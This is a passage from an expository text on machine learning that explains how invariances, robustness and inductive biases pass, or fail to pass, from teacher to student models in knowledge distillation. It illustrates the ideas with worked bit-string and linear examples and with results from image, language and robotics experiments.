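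Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so transfer does not always require LoRA. But the effect in language models depends on details that the theorem leaves out.

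## Invariances built into a teacher

An invariance is harder to pass on than a label because it concerns pairs of inputs. A teacher that is invariant to colour classifies a photograph and its recoloured copy the same way, but the student's training sample may include only the photograph.

A classifier f that is invariant to a change g satisfies f(g(x)) = f(x). A related property, equivariance, means that the output changes to match the input:

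f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

where g′ is the change in the output that corresponds to g. If a robot's camera image turns by 90°, the direction in which its hand should move across the table also turns by 90°, but the opening of its gripper should stay the same. The direction is equivariant and the opening is invariant. Invariance is the special case where g′ leaves the output alone.

### Sixteen strings in six orbits

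There are 16 strings of four bits. Rotating a string moves its first bit to the end, so 0001 becomes 0010, then 0100, then 1000, and then 0001 again. These four strings form an orbit, a set whose members turn into one another under rotation. The 16 strings fall into six orbits:

- 0000
- 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000
- 0011, 0110, 1100, 1001
- 0101, 1010
- 0111, 1110, 1101, 1011
- 1111

A classifier that can label each of the 16 strings independently as positive or negative has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible labellings. A rotation-invariant classifier must give every string in an orbit the same label, so with six orbits it has 2⁶ = 64. Exact invariance is therefore a prior that assigns zero probability to the other 65,472 labellings.

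Suppose the training sample is the single string 0001, labelled positive. Under a uniform prior over all labellings, 0010 has a 50% chance of being positive. Under a uniform prior over the 64 invariant labellings, 0010, 0100 and 1000 are all certain to be positive. The string 0011 stays at 50% under both priors because it belongs to another orbit. Invariance extends a label only within an orbit, so generalizing across orbits requires some other bias.

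*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) describes priors and built-in structure as "training data in disguise". In this example the invariance takes the place of ten labels, because six labels, one from each orbit, are enough to determine an invariant classifier, while an unrestricted one needs all 16.

A false invariance causes errors that more training examples cannot fix. If the correct rule is "positive when the first bit is 1", then 0001 and 1000 have different labels, but every invariant classifier gives them the same label and so gets one wrong. The best of the 64 invariant classifiers is right on 11 of the 16 strings. Handwritten digits pose a similar problem, since a slightly tilted 6 is still a 6 but an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

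A soft prior can express an approximate invariance. Suppose a labelling's prior probability is divided by 10 for each rotation step that changes the label. Once 0001 is known to be positive, 0010 has a 97% chance of being positive. If 0010 turns out to be negative, no labelling allowed by the exact prior fits both observations, but some allowed by the soft prior do, and they give 0100 a 66% chance of being negative, like its neighbour 0010.

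Data can also help decide whether to assume an invariance. Suppose all four strings in the orbit of 0001 are positive. These labels have probability 1/2 under the invariant prior and 1/16 under the unrestricted one, so they favour invariance by 8 to 1. The probability of the labels under a given prior is the marginal likelihood, P(D), which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) cites work by van der Wilk and colleagues that learns invariances from data by maximizing the marginal likelihood.

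### Hints and virtual examples

By the early 1990s, researchers were looking for general ways to give neural networks such knowledge. In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) defined a hint as any property that the target function is known to have. Formally, a hint is a set of functions that includes the target, such as the 64 invariant labellings.

His method turns every hint into examples. An example of an invariance hint is a pair of inputs x and x′ that should get the same answer, and the error of a hypothesis h on that pair is

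(h(x) − h(x′))².

If a network gives 0001 a score of 0.9 and 0010 a score of 0.4, the error is the squared difference, 0.25. Computing it doesn't require the correct label of either string. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on all the hints, with the labelled examples counted as one more hint. Since a penalty acts like the negative logarithm of a prior, the weight on an invariance hint determines how strongly the prior favours invariance.

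Abu-Mostafa set these weights through the training schedule. A hint with twice the weight supplies twice as many examples. In an adaptive version, the algorithm trains next on whichever hint currently has the largest error. The same framework covers other kinds of knowledge, for example that the output never falls as the input rises.

Abu-Mostafa (1993), in *Hints and the VC Dimension*, measured the value of a hint using the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For the strings, the invariance reduces this number from 16 to 6. He also estimated how many examples a learner needs to learn the hint itself. In a later review, *Hints* (1995), he called the artificial examples "virtual examples" and applied the method to forecasting exchange rates, where the data are very noisy. Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio (1998), in *Incorporating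 prior information in machine learning by creating virtual examples*, likewise treated virtual examples as a way to enlarge a training set that is too small.

The usual practice today is data augmentation, which alters labelled examples and keeps their labels. *Generative Hints* (2025) returns to the older idea by applying an explicit invariance penalty to generated, unlabelled inputs. It also uses ordinary augmentation on the labelled examples.

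### Tangent propagation

Some changes are continuous, such as turning an image by a small angle. Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, penalized the rate at which a network's output changes as such a change begins. Let s(α, x) be the input x after a change of size α, with s(0, x) = x. The tangent vector t is the derivative of s with respect to α at α = 0. For an image, t is roughly the difference between a slightly rotated copy and the original, pixel by pixel, divided by the angle. The penalty is

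μ · (rate of change of the output along t)²,

where μ sets its weight.

If the change in the three-point example is a shift in x₁, the tangent vector is (1, 0), and a linear student's score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, changes along it at the rate w₁. The penalty at each point is μw₁², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior on w₁ alone, centred on zero. As μ grows, w₁ shrinks towards zero and the boundary turns towards the horizontal line.

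Augmentation has nearly the same effect. Suppose that training shifts x₁ by a random amount with mean zero and variance v, and uses the squared error between the score s and a target y. The average error becomes

(s − y)² + v·w₁²,

which is the original error plus a tangent penalty with μ = v. For a linear score this is exact. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) derives the same kind of penalty for nonlinear models from a Taylor approximation, which is accurate when the changes are small.

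The tangent method can still train a network faster than adding altered examples. Simard and colleagues trained a small network on a function with three plateaus, using either several points on each plateau or one point and a zero derivative. The tangent method became stable after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 when using several points, and each pass took less computation. They attributed the difference to the altered examples being so similar to the originals that each added little information. But a tangent describes only small changes, so the penalty does not guarantee that a network will treat a digit the same way after a large rotation.

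### Architecture or altered examples

A designer can also build an invariance into the network's structure. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of its input. For example, a filter on the four-bit strings might output 1 wherever a bit and its right-hand neighbour are both 1, counting the first bit as the last bit's neighbour. It turns 0011 into 0010, and 0110 into 0100. Rotating the input rotates the output, so the filter is equivariant. Max pooling then takes the largest output, which is 1 for both strings and is invariant because rotation doesn't change it.

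Abnar and colleagues describe a convolutional network as a plain network with an "infinitely strong prior" over its weights. Regardless of the training data, this prior forces the weights at neighbouring positions to be equal and those outside each filter's small field to be zero.

Abu-Mostafa accepted that building a hint in directly, where possible, gives its full benefit, but this is not always practical. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, note that networks with built-in invariance to rotation or scale need more computation and a task-specific design. Some recent work on protein folding and the three-dimensional shapes of molecules therefore left the symmetry out of the architecture and relied on altered training examples.

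Augmentation requires choosing how far to alter each example. Bouyahia and colleagues bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data, and relate the bound to the largest distance an alteration can move an input. Larger alterations reduce memorization of individual examples but make the training data less like the data the model will be used on. Their analysis supports moderate alterations, which matches common experience. They also cite evidence that augmentation can improve accuracy on some classes while lowering it on others.

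### Recoloured photographs

Ojha and colleagues tested whether a student inherits its teacher's invariance to colour changes when the student trains only on unaltered colours. The teacher was a ResNet50 and the student a smaller ResNet18, both convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Only the teacher's training included random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

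They then made a recoloured copy of each of 50,000 test photographs and counted how often a model gave the original and the copy the same class. The teacher did so for 92.5% of the pairs. As a control, they distilled other students from a ResNet50 trained without colour changes.

| What the student learned to match | Agreement, colour-trained teacher | Agreement, ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent student) | 71.3% | 71.3% |
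| The teacher's class probabilities | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| The teacher's final features, by contrast with other images | 79.5% | 71.3% |
| The teacher's features in a middle layer | 72.2% | 72.4% |

In the control, distillation from the ordinary teacher also raised agreement a little, from 71.3% to 74.0%, when students matched class probabilities. The remaining 8.1 points depend on the teacher's colour training and make up nearly 40% of the gap between the independent student and the teacher. Better classification cannot explain them, since the students of both teachers classified about 71% of the test photographs correctly. Soft labels alone do not explain them either, since students trained on randomly softened true labels became only marginally more consistent.

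Matching features in a middle layer transferred none of the invariance. It does not constrain how later layers use colour, and agreement rose when Ojha and colleagues matched deeper layers instead.

A test with random crops showed a smaller effect. The teacher had trained on random crops of each photograph, and the students only on central crops. When given two crops that each covered 30% of a photograph, the independent student assigned them the same class 50.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the distilled student, which had trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The distilled student was also about four percentage points more accurate, so some of its extra agreement may come from being right more often.

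Another test used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's texture. A ResNet18 usually follows the texture. Of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture, only 21% matched the shape. Ojha and colleagues distilled it from a teacher trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks. The teacher's share was 81%. The student's share rose to 26% with a low weight on the teacher and 50% with a high weight. The high weight also lowered the student's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.

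Colour invariance can transfer to a student even though its training never pairs a photograph with its recoloured copy. The linear case suggests how this can happen, because a linear student that matches equal probabilities at (0, 0) and (1, 0) must give x₁ zero weight. Photographs of similar objects in different colours may provide comparable evidence for a neural network, but extending that evidence to new inputs still depends on the network's form.

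### Shifted and rescaled digits

The colour invariance came from the teacher's training examples, but Abnar and colleagues studied an invariance to shifts that came mostly from the teacher's architecture. They trained a convolutional network and a plain network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, on ordinary MNIST digits. On ordinary test digits, the convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and the plain one 98.5%. On shifted digits, the convolutional network was still 98.1% accurate, while the plain one fell to 37.3%.

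They then trained plain networks only on the probabilities that a teacher gave for the ordinary digits.

| Model | Rescaled digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent plain network | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Plain student of a plain teacher | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Plain student of a convolutional teacher | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Independent convolutional network | 96.2% | 98.1% |

The convolutional teacher helped much more than the plain one on both tests, so the benefit does not come from distillation in general. The student closed about two thirds of the gap for rescaled digits but less than a quarter for shifted ones.

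Blank pixels probably explain part of this difference. MNIST digits are centered, so pixels near the edges are blank in almost every training example. If blank pixels have the value zero, the weights attached to them receive no gradient and stay at their random starting values, whatever the teacher's answers are. A shifted digit can land on those pixels. The linear student had the same problem when its sample lacked (1, 0) and w₁ never moved. A convolutional network avoids it because a filter trained in the middle of the image also works at the edges.

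### From recurrent networks to transformers

Abnar and colleagues studied a broader inductive bias in a second set of experiments. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, applies the same function at each step, and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer processes all the words in parallel and can connect any two directly. The models had to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the singular noun "cabinet" stands between the verb and its plural subject, "keys".

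An independent recurrent network was right 97.7% of the time. The students included an ordinary transformer and two variants with some of the recurrent network's features. The first variant could use only earlier words when processing each word. The second had the same restriction and also applied the same layer repeatedly.

| Student | Independent | Taught by its own type | Taught by a recurrent network |
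|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Transformer restricted to earlier words | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| The same, with a repeated layer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.5% |

The recurrent teacher helped all three transformers, although the differences are small. The ordinary transformer closed about a quarter of its gap to the recurrent network. The transformer restricted to earlier words closed about three fifths of its gap, and the one that also had a repeated layer closed about seven tenths. A student seems to inherit more of a bias if its own architecture already has part of it.

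In another version, Abnar and colleagues trained the models to predict the next word and averaged their accuracy on verbs over groups of sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns. A transformer trained without a teacher scored 91.9%. The score rose to 93.0% with a recurrent teacher and fell to 89.6% with another transformer as the teacher. With a smaller recurrent teacher, the transformer scored 93.2% on verbs even though it predicted the next word less well than the transformer without a teacher, so that gain did not come from better language modelling in general.

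### Why transfer is partial

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) argues that a student receives only the part of a teacher's knowledge that the training objective and the training inputs target. An invariance is a fact about altered inputs, which ordinary distillation does not include. One remedy is to run the teacher on altered copies of the inputs and add its answers to the student's training, which requires no new labels. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) proposes weighting each example by how stable the teacher's answer is.

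The teacher must also contain information that the student would not learn from the sample alone. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found only marginal transfer in its basic experiments, where replacing the trained teacher with a random control gave the best test accuracy. Transfer was clearer when the teachers had been trained with augmentation. This fits the earlier accounting argument, since the designer uses outside knowledge to choose the augmentations. But the students' agreement with the teachers increased more on examples the teachers got wrong than on those they got right.

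A small student may also lack the capacity for an invariance. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, give the example of a model that compares two directions in space, x and y, by the cosine of the angle between them:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃.

Rotating both directions together does not change this value. The best a student with room for only two products can do is drop one, for example by computing x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. Its answer changes under rotation because it ignores one axis. The only rotation-invariant function it could compute is a constant. For random directions, the average squared error is 1/9 for the student that drops an axis and 1/3 for the best constant. Even perfect training on unlimited symmetric data would therefore favour the student that breaks the symmetry.

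Chlon and Chlon prove a general version of this result and extend it to distillation from an invariant teacher. They also trained small attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare pairs of inputs, to match a rotation-invariant similarity. With squared-error loss, the heads were almost perfectly symmetric at sizes 1, 4, 9 and 16, as the theory predicted, and clearly asymmetric at every other size up to 20. The argument applies to comparisons that pass through a narrow channel. It does not apply to properties of one input alone. The length of a vector, for example, stays the same under rotation, and one unit is enough to calculate it. Limited capacity in this sense therefore does not directly explain the colour results.

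Differences in architecture can also keep a student from learning its teacher's invariances. Ojha and colleagues repeated the colour test with Swin-Tiny, a transformer, as the teacher of a ResNet18. At one strength of colour change, agreement was 60.8% for the independent student, 75.3% for a student of the convolutional teacher, and only 62.5% for a student of the transformer. The convolutional teacher's student had also developed internal features more like its teacher's, while the transformer's student had done so only in the output layer. A likely reason is that a ResNet18 can match the transformer's answers on the training photographs more easily with its own kind of features, which respond differently to colour.

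A student can still learn from a teacher with a different architecture. The plain network learned a good deal from a convolutional teacher. In *Co-advise*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2021) taught a transformer using both a convolutional network and an involution network, whose filters vary with position but are shared between channels, the reverse of convolution. The two teachers had accuracies of about 78% and 77% on ImageNet. The student reached 82.0%, compared with 79.8% for the same type of transformer without a teacher and 81.2% for one taught by a single convolutional network with an accuracy of 82.9%.

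The type of teacher also mattered more than its accuracy in these experiments. An extra 100 passes through the training data made one convolutional teacher 9 points more accurate but hardly changed its student. Replacing a teacher with an equally accurate one of another type did change the student. Ren and colleagues recommend a student with few inductive biases when its teachers have different inductive biases. They measured ordinary accuracy and not invariance, so their results show that a student can learn useful information from a teacher with a different architecture, but not which of the teacher's properties it acquires.

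This advice is consistent with the results for verbs, where the students with more built-in structure gained most, because that structure matched the teacher's. A transformer or a plain network has few biases that would pull it away from a convolutional teacher's solution, whereas a convolutional student of a transformer has strong biases of its own. Whether a student's biases match the teacher's therefore probably matters more than how many it has.

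### Symmetric students of asymmetric teachers

A student can also have an invariance that its teacher lacks. Suppose a teacher gives the strings 0001, 0010 and 0100 a 0.9 probability of being positive, but gives 1000 only 0.2. A rotation-invariant student must give all four strings the same probability. If it trains on all four of the teacher's answers, the best match is their average, 0.725, which corrects the teacher's mistake on 1000. If it trains only on the answer for 1000, it repeats the mistake on the other three strings.

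In digit experiments by Abnar and colleagues, convolutional students of a plain teacher classified 97.6% of shifted digits correctly, compared with 98.1% for independent convolutional networks and only 37.3% for independent plain networks like the teacher. The students learned from the teacher's answers on ordinary digits, and their convolutional architecture let them apply what they learned to digits in other positions.

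*SymVD* (Choi, Kim and Han, 2026) applies this idea to robots. The teacher in the main experiment is OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The student is a much smaller network that is equivariant by design to 90° rotations of the workspace. It also learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards. If the task has the symmetry, some optimal policy has it too, so building it into the student does not rule out the best behaviour.

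The teacher's actions may not respect the symmetry, and the student cannot copy those that don't. Each action has five numbers. Two give the movement across the table, and the others give the vertical movement, the rotation of the hand and the opening of the gripper. Choi and colleagues average the action over the four rotations. A movement (a, b) across the table becomes (−b, a), (−a, −b) and (b, −a), and the four versions average to zero. The other three numbers do not change, so the distillation loss compares only those, and the student learns its movement across the table from rewards.

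The method also lowers the teacher's weight during training as the student's average reward approaches a target set 5% above the teacher's. This reduces the risk that a weak teacher will hold back a student that has caught up with it.

In simulations of opening a drawer and pulling a block, the student outperformed OpenVLA, but a student that lacked the symmetry and copied all five numbers did not. Because the two students differed in both architecture and loss, Choi and colleagues ran further tests on seven tasks with smaller, deliberately weak teachers. These tests included a symmetric student that copied the whole action. It did worse than the student trained with their method on every task, and in block pulling and object picking it sometimes did only as well as a student without the symmetry, or worse.

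The averaging discards the teacher's correct movements across the table along with the incorrect ones. A less drastic method would show the teacher all four rotated scenes, rotate its answers back and average them, which would keep what the four answers had in common. This was not possible in the experiments because the teacher worked from a fixed front view that could not rotate with the workspace.

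## Teachers prepared for a change in the data

An invariance prepares a classifier for a change known in advance, such as a rotation or a new colour. Developers often expect the data to change but don't know how. They can still train a teacher on more kinds of data than its student will see, or on inputs altered in whatever way does the most harm. In experiments, students have acquired anywhere from almost none to most of this preparation.

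### A prior over future conditions

Suppose that the sloping line in the three-point example is correct, but a user's classifier has the horizontal line as its boundary. If x₂ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 2, the classifier makes no errors at x₁ = 0, errs on 17% of inputs at x₁ = 1, and errs on 50% at x₁ = 3. The user sees an 80% chance that future inputs will resemble the sample, with x₁ equal to 0 or 1 equally often, and a 20% chance that x₁ will be 3. The expected error rate is

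0.8 · 8.3% + 0.2 · 50% = 16.7%.

The unlikely shift contributes 10 of the 16.7 points.

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are a prior over future conditions. Unlike a prior over hypotheses, it determines how much each error matters but not which answers are correct, so somebody still has to provide labels at x₁ = 3. Labels collected in advance remain valid because the correct answers don't change under covariate shift. A teacher trained on a mixture of conditions learns from both the developers' expectations, which are reflected in the mixture, and the correct answers, which the labels provide.

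Adversarial training prepares for the worst case instead of an average one. For each training input x with label y, it looks for the disturbance δ that raises the model's loss the most, without changing any feature by more than ε. It then trains the model on the disturbed input with the original label:

minimize the average of max loss(x + δ, y), where every |δⱼ| ≤ ε.

For images, the usual search takes small steps, often 20 of them. Each step moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, then trims any change larger than ε back to ε.

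With ε = 0.5 in the three-point example, (1, 0) can move to (1.5, 0.5), where the sloping line's score is 0.5 and its answer becomes "positive". The horizontal line classifies all three points correctly after any such disturbance. Adversarial training would therefore favour the horizontal line, so it also acts as a prior over hypotheses. This prior helps only if the correct answer stays the same within the permitted range, which it does not if the sloping line is the true boundary.

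### Accuracy and shift

Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, separate two reasons why a student may do worse in use than in training. They start from the gap Δ between the student's true loss on test inputs and its loss against the teacher's answers on the training sample, and write it as

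Δ = Ψ + Ω.

Ψ is the student's true loss on inputs like those in training, minus its loss against the teacher on the sample. It depends on how close the teacher's probabilities are to the true ones at such inputs, which the bound by Menon and colleagues also concerns. Ω is the true loss on test inputs minus the true loss on inputs like those in training. Ω would be zero without a shift.

Suppose a student's loss is 0.20 against the teacher on the training sample, 0.25 on new inputs of the same kind, and 0.90 on the inputs it receives in use. Then Ψ is 0.05 and Ω is 0.65. Making the teacher's probabilities more accurate on the training inputs would directly address only Ψ.

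Ω can still depend on the teacher, because two teachers can be equally accurate on the training inputs and lead to students with different boundaries elsewhere. A well-prepared teacher might therefore lower Ω without classifying any test inputs for its student.

### Grey digits and coloured digits

Ojha and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits in three styles: the original grey MNIST digits, digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. The teacher trained on all three. The student had the same architecture but trained only on the grey digits, using the teacher's probabilities and the true labels.

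Ojha and colleagues also measured how similar the boundaries of two networks were. They used both networks to classify points across a plane defined by three images in the space of all images, then measured the overlap between the resulting maps, where 1 means the maps are identical. They averaged the scores over 50 planes for each style.

| Test digits | Accuracy, independent student | Accuracy, distilled student | Similarity to teacher's boundary, independent | Similarity to teacher's boundary, distilled |
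|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.911 | 0.934 |
| Coloured background | 72.9% | 91.8% | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| Photographic background | 56.1% | 67.9% | 0.469 | 0.587 |

Distillation made little difference on grey digits, where the student had little left to learn, but a large difference on coloured ones. A student that matched the teacher's features in the last convolutional layer did even better on coloured digits, with 97.1% accuracy and a similarity of 0.798. Matching a middle layer had transferred no colour invariance in the photograph test, but here only two layers follow the matched layer, so matching it constrains most of the network.

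Ojha and colleagues compared these students only with an independent one. They did not include a student whose teacher was trained only on grey digits, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from distillation in general. Probably little of it does, since an unprepared teacher added only 2 to 5 points in the digit tests by Abnar and colleagues, compared with 19 points here.

Results were similar on two image datasets. VLCS combines four collections of pictures, and PACS consists of photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings. For both, the teacher was trained on all four sources and the student on three. On the collection left out of the VLCS student's training data, accuracy rose from 54.3% without a teacher to 71.8% with one, while on the other three it changed by at most slightly more than a point. The PACS student was trained without the photographs, and its accuracy on them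 rose from 40.9% to 49.9%, compared with gains of 1 to 3 points on the other sources.

In a further test, the teacher and student both learned from ImageNet photographs, without training on the new styles. Ojha and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same answer, right or wrong, to altered pictures. For one pair of convolutional networks, distillation raised agreement from 13% to 31% on silhouettes, from 22% to 29% on pictures repainted in other styles, and from 34% to 38% on sketches. (They report the largest rise for edge drawings in their text, but for silhouettes in their table.) Agreement on ordinary photographs rose only from 75.6% to 77.2%, perhaps because it had less room to rise. For a pair of transformers, agreement rose by 5 to 8 percentage points on every new style.

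The test shows that a teacher's answers to photographs can affect how a student responds to very different pictures, although the convolutional student still differed from its teacher on more than two thirds of the silhouettes. Agreement is also not the same as robustness, because a student can share its teacher's mistakes.

### Blond women and older men

A student does much worse if a spurious feature perfectly predicts the labels in its sample. Popp and colleagues built such a sample from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled female or male. They used 250 pictures per class. All the women were young and blond, and all the men were older and not blond. The test pictures covered all eight combinations of gender, age and hair colour. The teacher was a version of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures with captions, and the student was a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

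The teacher and student disagreed on 2,351 test pictures, and 96% of these belonged to groups absent from the sample. Six of the eight groups were absent, so we would expect many of the disagreements to be there anyway. A second test gives a clearer comparison because the absent groups made up only half of the test pictures. Its sample contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while all four combinations were equally common in the test pictures. The two absent combinations accounted for 94% of the disagreements.

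The student's average accuracy on faces was 94.0%, not far below the teacher's 99.0%. But on their worst groups, the teacher scored 91.9% and the student 53.4%. A student trained on the true labels alone scored 57.8%. The difference between the two students is within the variation between runs, so distillation on the original pictures did not measurably help the worst group. With a weaker version of CLIP as the teacher, the student scored only 38.4%.

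The results probably differ from those of the digit test because of the samples. Grey digits have no colour, so a student could not use colour instead of shape to match the teacher's answers. In the portraits, hair colour and age separate the two classes just as well as gender does, so a student can come close to the teacher's answers by using any of the three.

A linear student can have the same problem. Suppose the sample consists of (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the teacher's score is 2x₂, which ignores the spurious feature x₁. The teacher's scores at these points are −2 and 2. Gradient descent from zero gives the student the score x₁ + x₂, which matches both of the teacher's scores but relies on x₁ as much as on x₂. At (2, −1), the teacher's score is −2 and the student's is 1. Adding the teacher's score at (1, −1), which is also −2, would correct the student, because 2x₂ is the only linear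 score that fits all three points.

### Pictures on which teacher and student disagree

Popp and colleagues search for such inputs automatically. Their method, ConfiG, uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, and has four steps:

1. Distil a first student on the real pictures, so that it picks up their spurious features.
2. Take a real picture, such as one of a young blond woman, and find an internal code from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce it. Then change the text prompt from "female face" to "male face". The new picture tends to keep other features of the original, such as the blond hair.
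3. Adjust the code in up to ten small steps to reduce f² + (1 − t)², where f and t are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the new class.
4. Train a new student on the teacher's answers, replacing each real picture with a generated one half of the time.

Suppose the teacher gives "male" a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.90. The quantity in step 3 is then about 0.81. If an adjustment lowers the student's probability to 0.10 and leaves the teacher's unchanged, the quantity falls to about 0.01 and the search stops. The teacher's part of the formula keeps the picture recognizably male, while the student's part favours features that mislead the student, even if nobody knows in advance what those features are.

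The new student scored 88.2% in its worst group, up from 53.4%. Most of the gain came from changing the class in step 2, which raised the score to 87.0% without step 3. Step 3 without the change of class reached only 71.1%. The search for disagreement mattered more in a test with photographs of six sports, where the training and test pictures came from different places. There, changing the class raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.1%, and adding the search raised it to 58.7%.

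In the bird test, accuracy in the worst group rose from 13.0% to only 39.5%, far below the teacher's 93.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the background probably still misled the student more often than not. One likely reason is that "waterbird" covers many species that share no single visible trait. The teacher first recognized the species and then grouped them, but the prompts for new pictures named only "waterbird" or "landbird", and each real picture yielded just one new picture. The score rose to between 50% and 53% when Popp and colleagues added more variety through stronger ordinary augmentation, such as blending two pictures or pasting a patch of one into another.

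They also prove that suitable generated pictures reduce Ω, but the proof keeps the student fixed. In the earlier example, suppose the student's loss on the generated pictures is 0.85. If these pictures make up half of the training data, the loss on that data rises from 0.25 to 0.55. Ω then falls from 0.65 to 0.35, although the loss in use is still 0.90. The training data now better represent the difficulties the student will meet in use, but only the experiments show that a student trained on them makes fewer errors.

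### Paraphrases and weights

Widening the inputs is easier with text. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, published in September 2026, uses a language model to paraphrase each training example five times. The paraphrases change the tone, grammar, vocabulary or length but keep the meaning, and the method rejects any that would change the correct label. The teacher then answers the original and all five paraphrases. If its answer changes with the wording, it is probably relying on a spurious feature.

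The method, called invariance-weighted distillation, measures this dependence by D, the average distance between the teacher's answers to each pair of versions. The example's weight in the teacher's term of the loss is

w = exp(−D/τ),

rescaled so that the weights average one. With τ = 1, two examples with D = 0 and D = 0.5 get weights of 1.24 and 0.76. In Bayesian terms, the teacher counts as more labels where its answer does not depend on the wording.

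The table gives the results for a student from the DeBERTa family with about 71 million parameters. In HANS, the student must judge whether one sentence follows from another, in pairs where shared words are a poor guide to the answer. HANS scores are the percentage of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. In the other three tests, the student must find answers in a text, and the scores measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

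| Test | Ordinary distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| NewsQA | 39.5 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| SQuAD-v2 (same source as the training data) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |

On HANS, the paraphrases alone accounted for 8.6 of the 9.1 points gained. Weighting mattered more for a Qwen student, where it contributed 2.2 of the 3.3 points gained. Across both families, the weighted method beat paraphrases alone on all 16 tests with shifted data, but by only 1.6 points on average. Training the DeBERTa student on 50,000 examples instead of 5,000 had a larger effect, raising its HANS score from 52.0 to 68.2.

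The paper also proves that the weights reduce the influence of spurious features on training. But the proof assumes that the teacher's answers vary randomly between versions, with no systematic bias. A teacher that relies on the same shortcut in every version has D = 0, so the method gives its answer full weight.

On SQuAD-v2, the question-answering test that matched their training data, the DeBERTa student fell from 70.6 to 51.4 and the Qwen student from 75.5 to 48.8. The drop was about as large without the weights. The paper suggests that the paraphrases moved the training data too far from the original questions.

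Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the user's prior over future conditions. The DeBERTa student gains 15.6 points on NewsQA and loses 19.2 on SQuAD-v2. If future questions will resemble one of these two datasets, the method raises the expected score when the chance of meeting questions like NewsQA's is above 55%. The Qwen student gains 3.9 points and loses 26.6, so the chance would have to be above 87%.

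### When the teacher is not prepared

In *ShiftKD*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested more than 30 methods on five image datasets with two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test contains conditions that were absent from training, such as cartoons after photographs. In a correlation shift, features seen in training go with different classes in the test. In ColorMNIST, for example, colour matches the class for most training digits but for only 10% of test digits.

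The teachers in this benchmark had no access to the test conditions, but distillation still helped with diversity shift. On PACS, it raised the student's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.1%, close to the teacher's 82.6%. Averaged over the five datasets, plain distillation scored 56.3%, compared with 53.8% for an independent student. None of the 15 more elaborate ways of transferring a teacher's knowledge had a higher average.

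On ColorMNIST, the teacher scored 11.9%, the independent student 11.0% and the distilled student 12.9%. A classifier that used only colour would score about 10%, so all three relied almost entirely on colour, and the teacher had learned no better rule for the student to copy. Zhang and colleagues also tried a teacher trained by invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training sets. Its student scored 11.4%, compared with 10.3% for the student of an ordinary teacher. This is weak evidence about whether robustness transfers, because the teacher trained to be robust scored only 26.6%, well below chance.

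Extra inputs helped only slightly in this benchmark. The best form of augmentation raised the average for plain distillation from 56.3% to 57.3%, and random noise lowered it to 45.0%. An extra input is useful only if it separates features that tend to occur together in the sample, for example by showing a landbird on water, and random noise does not do this.

### Undisturbed images, disturbed images and gradients

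The results for faces and paraphrases suggest that robustness passes from teacher to student mainly at the inputs on which the student learns the teacher's answers. The coloured digits are an exception. Adversarially robust teachers allow a more direct test, because researchers can control whether the student trains on perturbed images.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, first distilled robust teachers using only undisturbed images. One teacher classified 44.5% of disturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its student classified 38.2% correctly. Students of an ordinary teacher scored 0%. In this case, the student acquired most of its teacher's robustness without the teacher being queried on disturbed images during distillation.

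Students of other robust teachers gained very little robustness. A larger teacher scored 45.8% on disturbed images, but its student scored 5.5%. That student classified 92.5% of undisturbed images correctly, more than its teacher's 84.4%, so it had learned the classes without learning the teacher's boundary. Perhaps the larger teacher fitted its training images so closely that its answers to them were almost hard labels. On CIFAR-100, the teacher scored 28.4% on disturbed images and the student 1.3%. Adding the true labels with a weight of only 5% reduced the student's score to 0.02%.

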